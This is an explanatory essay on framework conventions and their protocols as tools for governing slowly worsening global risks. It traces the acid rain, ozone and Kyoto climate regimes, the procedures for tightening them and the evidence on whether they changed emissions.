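# Framework conventions and protocols as a way to govern slowly worsening global risks

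## How a framework convention works

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets goals and general duties, creates permanent institutions, and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. Governments have used the design mainly for environmental harms that build up over years and cross borders, such as acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They have also used it for tobacco and for artificial intelligence (AI), which is covered by a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024.

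The initial convention is usually weak, and its drafters know it. They hope governments will agree to more once they have better evidence and some experience of working together. Young (2016) observes in *The Paris Agreement* that international regimes (a treaty together with the institutions and later agreements that grow around it) commonly begin with modest demands. Some then become steadily more ambitious, but others never do.

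### Two steps instead of one

Negotiators adopt a treaty text at a conference, but adoption alone does not bind any state. Each government then decides whether to ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to its obligations. The treaty enters into force once the required number or kind of states have ratified it, and those states become its parties.

An ordinary treaty goes through this sequence once. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study by Villalobos and Maas of whether AI needs a framework convention, calls this method "piecemeal": states regulate one part of a larger problem, as it stands when they negotiate, and create no procedure for further agreements. With a framework convention, states go through the sequence at least twice, first for a general treaty and later for protocols that turn its general duties into specific ones. The glossary of InforMEA, a United Nations portal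 on environmental treaties, defines a protocol as a separate agreement that parties to the convention must sign and ratify. A state can therefore belong to the convention for decades and have no obligations under any protocol. Most protocols admit only states that have already joined the convention.

No special body of law governs framework conventions. They came into use after the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which does not mention them. Matz-Lück (2009) concludes in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* that they are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. Any flexibility a convention has comes from the clauses its negotiators managed to write into it.

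The category also lacks a sharp boundary. Some conventions are hybrids, with precise rules where states already agree and general language elsewhere. Villalobos and Maas, citing Matz-Lück, give the example of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated transport in detail and left liability to a protocol. An encyclopedia definition quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) covers treaties that leave the details to either national legislation or protocols.

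Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, give several reasons for not writing a strong treaty at once. It takes time to agree that a problem exists and on what to do about it. Governments want to try a policy before committing to it. The science and the available technology change. States also hesitate to give authority to an institution with no track record. The paper's best illustration of that last point is the European Court of Human Rights, although the court did not grow out of a framework convention. States adopted the underlying treaty in 1950, and the court took eight years to come into being, two more to decide a case and another eight to find a violation. By 1970 it had issued nine judgments. When Bodansky and Diringer wrote, it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. They add that such growth is not inevitable and that regimes sometimes go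 backwards, either because interest fades or because the rules go further than governments will tolerate.

### The three kinds of clause

Villalobos and Maas, following Matz-Lück, identify at least three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention: objectives, broad commitments, and provisions that set up bodies for further negotiations. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* contains examples of each.

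A framework convention's objective also applies to its later protocols. The ozone treaty's objective is to protect human health and the environment from the harmful effects of human activities that modify the ozone layer.

The convention's broad commitments, though vague, bind states from the day it enters into force. Article 2 obliges parties to take "appropriate measures", each according to its means and capabilities. They must cooperate in research and observation, and work together on further measures with a view to adopting protocols. They must also control harmful activities under their jurisdiction, but only "should it be found" that those activities damage the ozone layer or are likely to. The article contains no figures or dates, so it is hard to breach, which is a large part of why governments could sign it. Lawyers also call these duties "law-making", meaning that each party owes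 them whether or not the others perform.

A framework convention also sets up bodies to carry out its work. Member states meet regularly as the Conference of the Parties (COP) to take decisions and negotiate further instruments. Under the Vienna Convention, the COP had to meet within a year of the treaty's entry into force and at regular intervals after that. It reviews the scientific evidence and the parties' reports on their actions, sets up subsidiary bodies, and can adopt amendments and protocols. A secretariat prepares the meetings and compiles the reports. The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* has a similar structure, with an objective in Article 2, commitments in Article 4, a COP in Article 7, a secretariat in Article 8, and amendments, annexes and protocols in Articles 15 to 17.

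Any treaty may have an objective and a few general duties. A framework convention adds a standing meeting with a mandate to produce more law, so governments do not have to agree each time on whether to talk and with whom.

### How the rules tighten, and who must agree

The routes to stronger commitments differ mostly in whose consent they need.

Under the Vienna Convention, the secretariat must circulate a draft protocol at least six months before the Conference of the Parties (COP) meets to adopt it. COPs often decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no state formally objects. Each state then chooses whether to ratify the protocol, which binds only those that do. Protocols suit problems that can be split into parts. Joossens (2000), in *From public health to international law*, argued that their main advantage is that states need not settle every issue in a single document,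 and discussed eight subjects that might each have a protocol under a tobacco treaty.

An amendment changes a text that states have already ratified. Under the Vienna Convention, parties must seek consensus on an amendment and may vote only as a last resort. Adopting a change to the convention then requires three-fourths of the parties present and voting, while a change to a protocol requires two-thirds. An adopted amendment to the convention takes effect only after three-fourths of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. With 100 parties, 75 would have to ratify, and the other 25 could remain under the old text indefinitely. For protocols, the default ratification threshold is two-thirds. The states in the ozone regime soon found this process slow. In UNEP's *Decision II/16*, the parties to the ozone protocol recommended a review of the convention's amendment article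 to speed up the procedure for protocols.

The convention restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. A new annex adopted by the COP binds every party that does not object in writing within six months, so a party must act to opt out rather than to opt in. Young describes a similar rule for the annexes of the main treaty on pollution from ships.

An adjustment goes further. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows the parties to cut the permitted production or consumption of a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them, with no new ratification and no right to opt out. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision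 normally takes effect six months after official notice. A United Nations notice on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records that the parties adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and that most of them entered into force for every party on 5 August 1996, about eight months later. States consented to this procedure in advance and in general terms when they ratified the protocol. It covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists, and adding a new one requires the slower amendment procedure.

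A COP can also act without changing the treaty. The COP of the tobacco convention, for example, has adopted guidelines on how to carry out the treaty, as Bettcher and colleagues describe in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Guidelines need the agreement of the parties at the meeting but not ratification. They ordinarily create no new legal duty, but they can make a vague one more specific. Bodansky and Diringer report that parties to the wetlands treaty worked out the meaning of "wise use" in this way. Parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species went further, they report, and created a standing committee that the treaty does not mention. That committee then recommended trade suspensions against states that persistently broke the rules. Germelmann, a legal scholar, sees such powers as a rudimentary counterpart to the European Union's secondary legislation.

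Renewed pledges require the least agreement among states. Under pledge and review, the method used in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate, each state sets its own target and the others review it. A state can raise its target without the others' consent, but a majority of states cannot force it to do so. Such systems therefore depend on a ratchet, a rule or process meant to make each round of commitments at least as strong as the last.

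Parties to a framework convention may not use the procedures it provides for strengthening their commitments. Young finds few international agreements whose obligations tighten automatically. Doing nothing is nearly always easier, because agendas are crowded and officials who have just concluded one agreement move on to other problems. Even where every party would gain from stronger rules, progress tends to be only as fast as the least willing party will accept, which the political scientist Arild Underdal named the law of the least ambitious program. Young counts financial assistance to poorer members among the mechanisms for strengthening commitments. Voting rules can also help, sometimes by accident. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set its catch quotas at zero, supposedly for ten years, but replacing the moratorium would take a three-fourths majority, which nobody had assembled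 by the time Young wrote.

### What supporters hope for and critics fear

The most practical hope for a framework convention is that it will attract wide membership. General duties are easy to accept, so states that would never sign the same detailed treaty can still join the same regime. Once they have joined, joint monitoring and research may lead them to a shared understanding of the problem. Repeated meetings may also create norms, so that states begin to have to justify conduct that used to pass without comment. Postponing the details also has option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. Villalobos and Maas give this last benefit particular weight for AI because multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed treaty written too early could fix the wrong rules for decades.

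The obvious concern about starting with a framework convention is that later agreements will be delayed. In the examples Villalobos and Maas collect, agreements made under a convention entered into force between four months and twenty-two years after the convention did. They also report an argument by Matz-Lück that raises a more serious concern. If states could agree only on a framework, they were probably deadlocked on substance, and they will face the same deadlock when they start negotiating the protocol.

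Critics also fear that governments will do only the minimum that a vague duty requires and treat the matter as closed. At worst, the regime may create only the appearance of action. Villalobos and Maas borrow the phrase "empty institutions" for such bodies, which meet and report but have little power to change anything.

These hopes and fears mostly come from the looseness of a framework convention's duties. Nearly every state can accept loose duties, but they also let each state carry on as before. Researchers have used statistical tests across many treaties and studies of norms and learning to try to settle whether the duties become more demanding over time.

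### Why compliance is a poor measure

Compliance with a treaty means doing what it requires, and the treaty's effect is the difference it makes to the outcome. Parties can comply fully with one that has no effect, so checking compliance isn't enough to judge a treaty.

Suppose that ten countries emit a pollutant, and that each would cut its emissions by 5 units without a treaty, perhaps because cleaner equipment is getting cheaper. The total cut would be 50 units. Treaty A requires each country to cut 5 units. All ten comply, but emissions fall no further than they would have without the treaty.

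Treaty B requires only four countries to cut, but by 20 units each. Three comply, so compliance is 75 per cent. The fourth cuts only the 5 units it would have cut without the treaty, as does each of the six countries outside it. The total cut is three times 20 plus seven times 5, or 95 units, which is 45 more than there would have been without Treaty B.

What separates the two is depth: how far a treaty makes states change what they would have done without it. Treaty A has a depth of zero, while Treaty B demands 15 units more from each member than it would have cut anyway. In a case this simple the added cut is the number of countries taking part, times the share that comply, times the depth:

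- Treaty A: 10 × 1.00 × 0 = 0
- Treaty B: 4 × 0.75 × 15 = 45

Participation matters, then, but it cannot rescue a treaty with no depth. (Bodansky and Diringer use "deep" more broadly, for a regime with strong institutions, legal force, strict and precise commitments and serious review. Those features may well produce depth in the narrower sense, but a precise and legally binding promise to do what one was going to do anyway has none.)

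The compliance rate is a poor guide to the added cut, as small changes to the example show. If the fourth country had cut 15 units instead of 5, it would still be in breach and compliance would still be 75 per cent, but the added cut would rise from 45 to 55. If instead the six outsiders had cut nothing because others were now doing the work, the added cut would fall to 15, and compliance would again be unchanged.

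With real treaties, nobody can observe the 5 units, so the baseline has to be estimated from trends before the treaty, the behaviour of states that stayed out, or what industry was already planning. High compliance with a weak convention is therefore almost no evidence of whether it worked, and a missed target under a demanding protocol does not prove that the protocol failed. To judge each case, one needs to know what states promised first, what they added later, how long the addition took, and what would have happened without the treaty. Treaty texts and dates establish the first three. The last is always an estimate, and most disagreements about whether a treaty worked are about that estimate.

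## Acid rain and ozone: the treaties that set the pattern

Two air pollution regimes gave later negotiators their model. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which covers Europe and North America, began with no emission limits and now has eight protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts either, but about two and a half years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which did. Sachs (2019), in *The Paris Agreement in the 2020s*, notes that scholars regularly cite such treaties as grounds for optimism that a shallow agreement can become a deep one. Both regimes did get stricter, but it is much less clear that the weak first treaty was the reason or, for acid rain, that the stricter rules changed what states did.

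### Monitoring before cuts

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that sulphur dioxide from across Europe was acidifying rain and lakes. Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial states, where most delegates thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the Swedish delegate persuaded them only when he pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. Eleven countries then joined an OECD study. Its modellers drew up tables, later known as "blame matrices", of how much of each country's pollution came down in each of the others. The study concluded in 1977 that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European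 country.

Western governments could not deal with this alone, because much of the sulphur came from the Eastern bloc. In 1977, a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, started for both halves of Europe. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) then hosted treaty negotiations. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, credits a Soviet initiative and strong Norwegian engagement with opening them.

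The resulting convention obliged its parties only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent air pollution". UNECE's *Clearing the Air* (2004), a history written by people who had worked on the treaty, reports that governments were reluctant to accept binding cuts and that few people thought the convention suitable for imposing them. The convention was first used to build trust between two political blocs that needed something uncontentious to cooperate on. It provided for monitoring and research, which Bodansky and Diringer believe reduced uncertainty and helped convince states to act. Even the first protocol, in 1984, contained no emission limits; it divided the cost of running EMEP among the parties through mandatory contributions.

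### From a flat cut to critical loads

Alarm about Germany's forests changed the politics of acid rain. In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was seriously threatening Europe's trees, and newspapers published many photographs of dying forests. The alarms were often exaggerated, according to Grennfelt and colleagues, and researchers found it hard to establish that acid deposition was the only cause. But the states that wanted action formed a "30 per cent club" within the convention, and governments adopted the club's target in the sulphur protocol they signed in Helsinki in July 1985. Each party had to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

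A flat percentage cut is simple to negotiate and check, but it does not account for what a state has already done, what further cuts would cost, or where the pollution lands. The United Kingdom stayed out of the protocol because, as the minister William Waldegrave explained to Parliament, it gave no credit for the country's large reductions before 1980 and meeting the 1993 deadline would take too much investment (Hansard, 1985). The government aimed instead for the same 30 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s.

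The next two protocols gave states more leeway. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides required most parties only to return emissions to 1987 levels by the end of 1994, control pollution from large existing plants, and set emission standards for major new sources. The 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone at ground level, let each state choose one of three targets.

In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base new negotiations on critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest annual deposition at which harm to natural ecosystems is unlikely in the long term. Critical loads vary a great deal with soil type. They set targets for the places where pollution lands rather than for the chimneys that emit it, so negotiators need to know which chimneys affect which places.

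Each country mapped its own critical loads, following manuals prepared in the Netherlands. The monitoring network and its transport models supplied the share of each country's emissions that reached each place. Economists supplied the cost of cutting. A computer model could then look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposition down to a chosen level. In symbols, if country *i* emits *eᵢ*, cuts *rᵢ* at a cost *cᵢ(rᵢ)*, and sends a fraction *aᵢⱼ* of its remaining emissions to place *j*, where the permitted deposition is *Lⱼ*, the problem is:

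minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(rᵢ), subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ for every place *j*

An invented case with two countries and one lake district shows why a uniform cut is rarely the answer. Country A emits 100 units of sulphur, and 8 per cent of it reaches the lakes. Country B emits 40 units, and 20 per cent reaches them. The lakes therefore receive 16 units, but their critical load is 10. Cutting emissions by one unit costs €1 million in A and €2 million in B.

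- A flat 30 per cent cut costs €54 million and leaves deposition at 11.2 units, still too high.
- A flat cut large enough to protect the lakes, 37.5 per cent, costs €67.5 million.
- Having B alone cut 30 units also protects the lakes, for €60 million, although each unit costs twice as much there.

Real models handle many places at once, and costs that rise as cuts deepen, so they spread the work more widely than this.

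The convention's members adopted the model of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, as the official basis for the second sulphur protocol. The protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own emission ceilings for 2000, 2005 and 2010. Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom, which had declined to sign the first sulphur protocol in 1985, signed the second. In 1999 the Gothenburg Protocol extended the method to four pollutants together. WRI's *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You’ve Never Heard Of* attributes this step largely to the critical loads approach.

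### Did the sulphur protocols reduce emissions?

InforMEA reports that the 21 parties to the 1985 protocol together cut sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993. All of them met the 30 per cent target, and eleven reached at least 60 per cent. InforMEA attributes these cuts to the protocol.

According to the protocol's preamble on InforMEA's portal, a number of states had already decided to make the 30 per cent cut, which is a reason to doubt the protocol's effect. If the states that signed were the ones that found the cut easy, their high compliance is not evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. Several Eastern European governments signed and then did very little. Emissions there fell substantially only after communist rule and much of the region's heavy industry collapsed around 1990, but those reductions still counted towards the target.

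Researchers have tried to estimate what emissions would have been without the protocols by comparing states that ratified with states that did not. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. In their simplest comparison, emissions fell about 6 per cent a year faster under the 1985 protocol. When they allowed each country its own trend, the estimate fell to about 3 per cent, and the estimate for the 1994 protocol was about 4 per cent. They then randomly assigned 1,000 sets of placebo protocols to see how often chance would produce effects that large. The real protocols looked effective under some methods of assigning placebos but not others, so Aakvik and Tjøtta drew no definite conclusion. They also noted that most countries were already cutting sulphur emissions by the early 1980s.

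*Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) gives the most favourable estimate. For each ratifying country, Isaksen built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries outside the protocol whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. She left out Germany and the countries most affected by the Soviet collapse, so deindustrialisation in the East cannot explain her result. When she counted from 1980, the protocol's baseline year, sulphur emissions were 23 per cent below the synthetic control after five years and 22 per cent after ten. The effect was small and statistically insignificant when she counted from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force.

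Isaksen defends the earlier date by arguing that the 1979 convention was aimed at sulphur and that states may have acted in anticipation. That is plausible, but the whole gap had opened by about 1985, the year the protocol was signed, so the legal obligation cannot have produced it directly. Either the convention and the talks under it led governments to cut emissions before they were bound to, or the governments that ratified were those whose emissions were already falling for other reasons. Isaksen acknowledges the second possibility. Matching countries on their 1970s emissions does not rule it out, because a country could already have been building nuclear power stations that would not displace coal and oil until the 1980s.

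Other studies that Isaksen reviews are less encouraging. Ringquist and Kostadinova compared 19 countries and found no significant effect from the 1985 protocol. Finus and Tjøtta simulated what each state would have done purely in its own interest and found that the 1994 targets required little more. If they are right, the critical loads approach made the rules much better designed without making them much more demanding.

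The evidence is better for the nitrogen protocol, although it looks weaker. Isaksen puts emissions 11 per cent below the synthetic control after five years and 18 per cent after ten, counting from 1987, only a year before the protocol was signed. An earlier study by Bratberg and colleagues used a different method and found an effect of about 2 per cent a year, close to Isaksen's five-year figure. A freeze can still constrain emissions if they would otherwise have grown.

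The convention's long-run record is still impressive, with European sulphur dioxide emissions down by 80 per cent or more from their peak. But membership of the protocols remained uneven. Iceland and Turkey ratified the convention in 1983, but by 2018 neither had ratified any of the protocols limiting sulphur, nitrogen oxides or volatile compounds.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, four months before the first sulphur protocol. It set up reporting and research on the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, but did not regulate the chemicals that destroy it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, were mainly suspected. Negotiators had discussed controls on CFCs but failed to agree, so the conference passed a resolution asking for talks on a protocol to continue.

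In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries received a grace period and, from 1990, a fund to help with their costs.

Halving CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer. The protocol mattered because its parties could tighten it quickly through the adjustment procedure, in which a single decision binds them all. Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years, and a party can then propose a stricter limit on a listed chemical. The 1987 voting rule gave more weight to big consumers by requiring a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 the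 parties replaced the consumption condition with today's separate majorities among developing and developed countries.

In practice, parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably matters, though, since a state that holds out knows the others could outvote and bind it. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment, which no parliament had to ratify, to turn the halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they used another to bring the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

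Adding new chemicals or new kinds of obligation requires the slower amendment procedure. The parties have adopted five amendments and each time let the amendment take effect after 20 ratifications, well below the default of two-thirds of the parties.

| Amendment | What it added | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | More CFCs, two chlorine-based solvents, the fund for developing countries | 1992 |
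| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs), methyl bromide and HBFCs | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | 1999 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, limits on HCFC production | 2002 |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, to be phased down over several decades | 2019 |

The Kigali Amendment is an unusual part of an ozone treaty because it covers HFCs, which do almost no harm to ozone. Industry had adopted HFCs to replace the chemicals the protocol banned, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties therefore used the ozone regime to address a climate problem it had helped create.

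The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Restrictions on exports to non-parties followed, and the article provided for bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party that met the protocol's limits and reported its data could be exempted. Producers outside the protocol therefore lost their customers in member countries, and non-parties that imported CFCs risked losing their suppliers. Each new member shrank the market outside the protocol. The import ban also made it harder for factories to move to a non-party and continue selling to the countries they had left. The 1985 sulphur protocol had no equivalent, so the United Kingdom could refuse to sign it without a trade penalty.

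### Did the Vienna Convention cause the Montreal Protocol?

The Vienna Convention can be read as support for the two-step model. States that could not agree on controls in 1985 agreed to do research and keep talking. When alarming evidence arrived, they already had a treaty to which they could add a protocol, and they did so 30 months after adopting the convention. Starting from nothing would surely have taken longer, though nobody can say by how much.

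Sachs attributes the tightening to the nature of the problem. New science on the health effects of ozone loss convinced governments that inaction would be costly, and bargaining was simple because only a handful of developed countries produced most of the chemicals. Most importantly, manufacturers such as DuPont, an American chemical company, could develop substitutes. Young puts DuPont's share of the world market at about a quarter in the mid-1980s, and says its support for phasing out CFCs did much to speed up the process later. Governments were in an unusually good position because they were negotiating with so few firms, one of which had come to support a phase-out.

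The dates favour this second reading, at least for the first step. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so its Conference of the Parties had not yet met when they did so. The standing institutions meant to distinguish a framework convention from an ordinary treaty therefore had no part in producing the protocol. The 1985 resolution may have helped, but a conference can pass a resolution calling for more talks without adopting a convention.

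Sachs's explanation is weaker for developments after 1987, because the protocol helped bring about the substitutes. DuPont committed to ending CFC production only in March 1988, six months after the Montreal conference. Young observes that regimes often cost a fraction of what opponents predicted, partly because firms start to innovate once a regime is in place, and gives ozone as the clearest example. Firms had little reason to invest in expensive replacements while CFCs remained legal and cheap. The protocol's limits gave them a reason, the replacements made stricter limits affordable, and the adjustment procedure let governments adopt those limits before the next round of ratifications.

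The ozone case is therefore decent evidence for including trade restrictions and an easy tightening procedure in a protocol when an industry has few producers, but poor evidence that a weak convention will lead to such a protocol. The acid rain convention is somewhat better evidence for starting with a framework, since its members spent years building the shared measurements they needed to negotiate over critical loads. However, the monitoring programme started two years before the convention was signed.

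## The climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, 1992 to 2012

Governments tried to repeat the success of the ozone treaties with climate change by adopting a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding national limits in 1997. When the protocol's first round ended in 2012, every country still taking part was on course to comply, at least formally. But the United States had never joined, Canada had left, and Japan and Russia had refused new targets.

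### Vague duties and a voluntary number

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) was adopted in May 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. Its preamble recalls the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it does not define that level.

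The duties that bind every party mostly concern planning and reporting. Under Article 4.1 each state must draw up policies on climate change and report on them, but it chooses the policies itself. *Evolution of the International Climate Effort* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2014) calls this a version of pledge and review, a phrase that negotiators were already using at the time. Developed countries also agreed to provide "new and additional" money to help developing countries meet their obligations.

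The convention's binding duties were vague. Its only numerical target is in Article 4.2, which gives developed countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. According to the United Nations University, the European Community, Japan and most other countries supported this target, but the United States opposed it, and the text left it as a voluntary goal. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994) records that the Community and its member states reaffirmed their own objective of stabilising carbon dioxide when they signed.

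### The missing voting rule

The convention required its Conference of the Parties (COP) to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. At the first COP, in 1995, governments agreed on nearly all the draft rules but not the one on voting. Many states wanted to allow a majority vote when consensus failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for protocols, and donor countries wanted it for decisions about money. Since adopting a voting rule itself took consensus, the states that expected to lose votes could prevent voting altogether. Every COP since has provisionally applied the draft rules without the voting rule. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed amending the convention to allow voting, but the proposal was not adopted.

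Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. It also gives the chair considerable discretion, because the chair must decide whether a late objection counts. At Cancún in 2010, the chair declared a package of decisions adopted over Bolivia's open objection. A lone objector therefore cannot count on a veto, though it is hard to imagine a chair overruling the United States or China in the same way.

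Negotiators of a new climate protocol therefore cannot threaten a vote, a threat that probably helps the parties to the Montreal Protocol reach consensus. *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor 2016) argues that because countries want very different things, talks among all of them end in either gridlock or Underdal's least ambitious program. Governments can also limit which countries take on duties, as they did at Kyoto.

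### How the Kyoto targets worked

In the Berlin Mandate, the first COP judged the voluntary aim inadequate and ordered talks on targets for developed countries alone. In a declaration the next year, ministers said the targets would be legally binding. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, less than four years after the convention entered into force.

The protocol set binding numerical limits for named states to meet by a fixed date, an approach known as targets and timetables. Its Annex B listed a target for each developed country. Together, these targets amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from the base year, usually 1990. They covered six greenhouse gases and applied to average emissions over 2008–2012, so that a single cold winter or recession would not decide whether a country met its target.

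| Party | Target relative to base year |
|---|---|
| European Union (15 members at the time) | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
| Japan, Canada | −6% |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | 0% |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

Negotiators bargained over these figures country by country and did not derive them from an agreed limit on total emissions. The designers of the second sulphur protocol, by contrast, had tried to base its cuts on critical loads. The European Union then divided its 8 per cent cut among its members, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 per cent while Portugal could increase its own by 27 per cent.

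Each target became a stock of allowances, with one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of −6 per cent received 94 million allowances for each of the five years, or 470 million altogether. After the period ended it had to hand in one unit for every tonne it had emitted:

emissions over five years ≤ initial allowances + units acquired − units sold

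If the country emitted 490 million tonnes, it could still comply by acquiring 20 million units abroad. It could buy spare allowances from another country with a target or, under joint implementation, pay for a project that cut emissions in such a country and receive credits converted from that country's allowances. Neither method changed the total that developed countries could emit.

Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism did raise that total, because they came from projects in developing countries, which had no limits. Suppose a Japanese company paid a Chinese factory to destroy waste gas equivalent to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Japan then emitted a million tonnes more. World emissions stayed the same if the factory would otherwise have released the gas, but rose by a million tonnes if it would have destroyed the gas anyway. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-Post Evaluation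 of the Kyoto Protocol*, counted 7,418 registered projects, which had issued 1.4 billion credits by the start of 2014. About 55 per cent of the credits came from destroying industrial gases, and ten large projects of this kind accounted for 45 per cent.

The protocol left out international aviation and shipping. Their emissions in the participating countries rose by 52 per cent between 1990 and 2012.

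### Surplus allowances and a weak penalty

Russia and Ukraine had agreed not to exceed their 1990 emissions, but by 1997 the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut emissions there and in much of Eastern Europe far below 1990 levels. The resulting spare allowances became known as "hot air". Morel and Shishlov put the fall in the former communist countries between the base year and 1997 at 2.22 billion tonnes a year, or 18.5 per cent of the base-year emissions of all the countries that eventually took part. If the allowances had not included this fall, the participating countries' joint target would have been a cut of about 22.5 per cent instead of 4.

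Negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it, but the United States then withdrew. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate, concluded before the first round began that developed countries as a whole would probably meet the target "with virtually no effort". It attributed this to the American withdrawal and to the larger allowances for forests that governments had agreed in 2001.

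A large surplus also weakened the incentive to check projects. If Ukraine credited a reduction that would have happened anyway, it gave up an allowance it did not need. France had few spare allowances, so generous crediting would have put its target at risk. Morel and Shishlov found that for projects at nitric acid plants, Ukraine used the most lenient baseline it could and France used a much stricter one.

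In 2001, governments agreed on the penalty for missing a target. A country that exceeded its allowances would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowances for the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. A shortfall of 100 million tonnes would reduce the next period's allowances by 130 million tonnes. But states had not yet negotiated the next period's targets, so a country expecting a penalty could ask for a target generous enough to offset it, or decline to take one. It could also leave the protocol on one year's notice. Making the penalty legally binding would have required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

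### How Russia came to decide the protocol's fate

The protocol could enter into force only once at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions requirement protected early ratifiers from being bound while the large emitters stayed out, but it gave a great deal of power to the last large emitter to decide.

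The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17 per cent.

- If every developed country except the United States ratified, the share was 100 − 36 = 64 per cent, enough for entry into force.
- If Russia stayed out as well, it was 64 − 17 = 47 per cent, and the protocol failed.

After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, any group of countries with more than 9 per cent could block it. Japan, with about 8.5 per cent, could not quite do so alone, but it could have done so together with Australia, which had about 2 per cent and refused to ratify until 2007. Hesitant governments therefore had a strong position in the 2001 talks on the detailed rules, which probably helps to explain why those rules gave such generous credit for forests.

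Russia ratified the protocol in 2004. Morel and Shishlov write that it arguably did so in exchange for the European Union's support for its application to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, compared with less than a year and a half for the Montreal Protocol.

### Did anyone miss a target?

Sachs writes that Japan, Australia and New Zealand missed their Kyoto targets. This claim relies on a 2012 newspaper article that compared the targets with emissions up to 2010, before the commitment period had ended and countries had settled their accounts.

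The final emission figures and records of unit transfers, which became available at the end of 2015, give a different result. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used them in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* and found that 27 of the 36 countries that took part throughout emitted no more than their targets allowed. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) all made up the difference with units from abroad.

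Sachs is therefore half right about Japan, whose domestic emissions exceeded its target but which complied under the treaty's rules. Japan had prepared for this for years, and by the end of 2013 it held or had bought nearly 400 million units. Australia and New Zealand were not among the nine, but they owed their compliance to the rules on land use. A country whose land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could add those emissions to its baseline. This raised Australia's allowance by 31.6 per cent of base-year emissions, on top of the 8 per cent increase its target already permitted.

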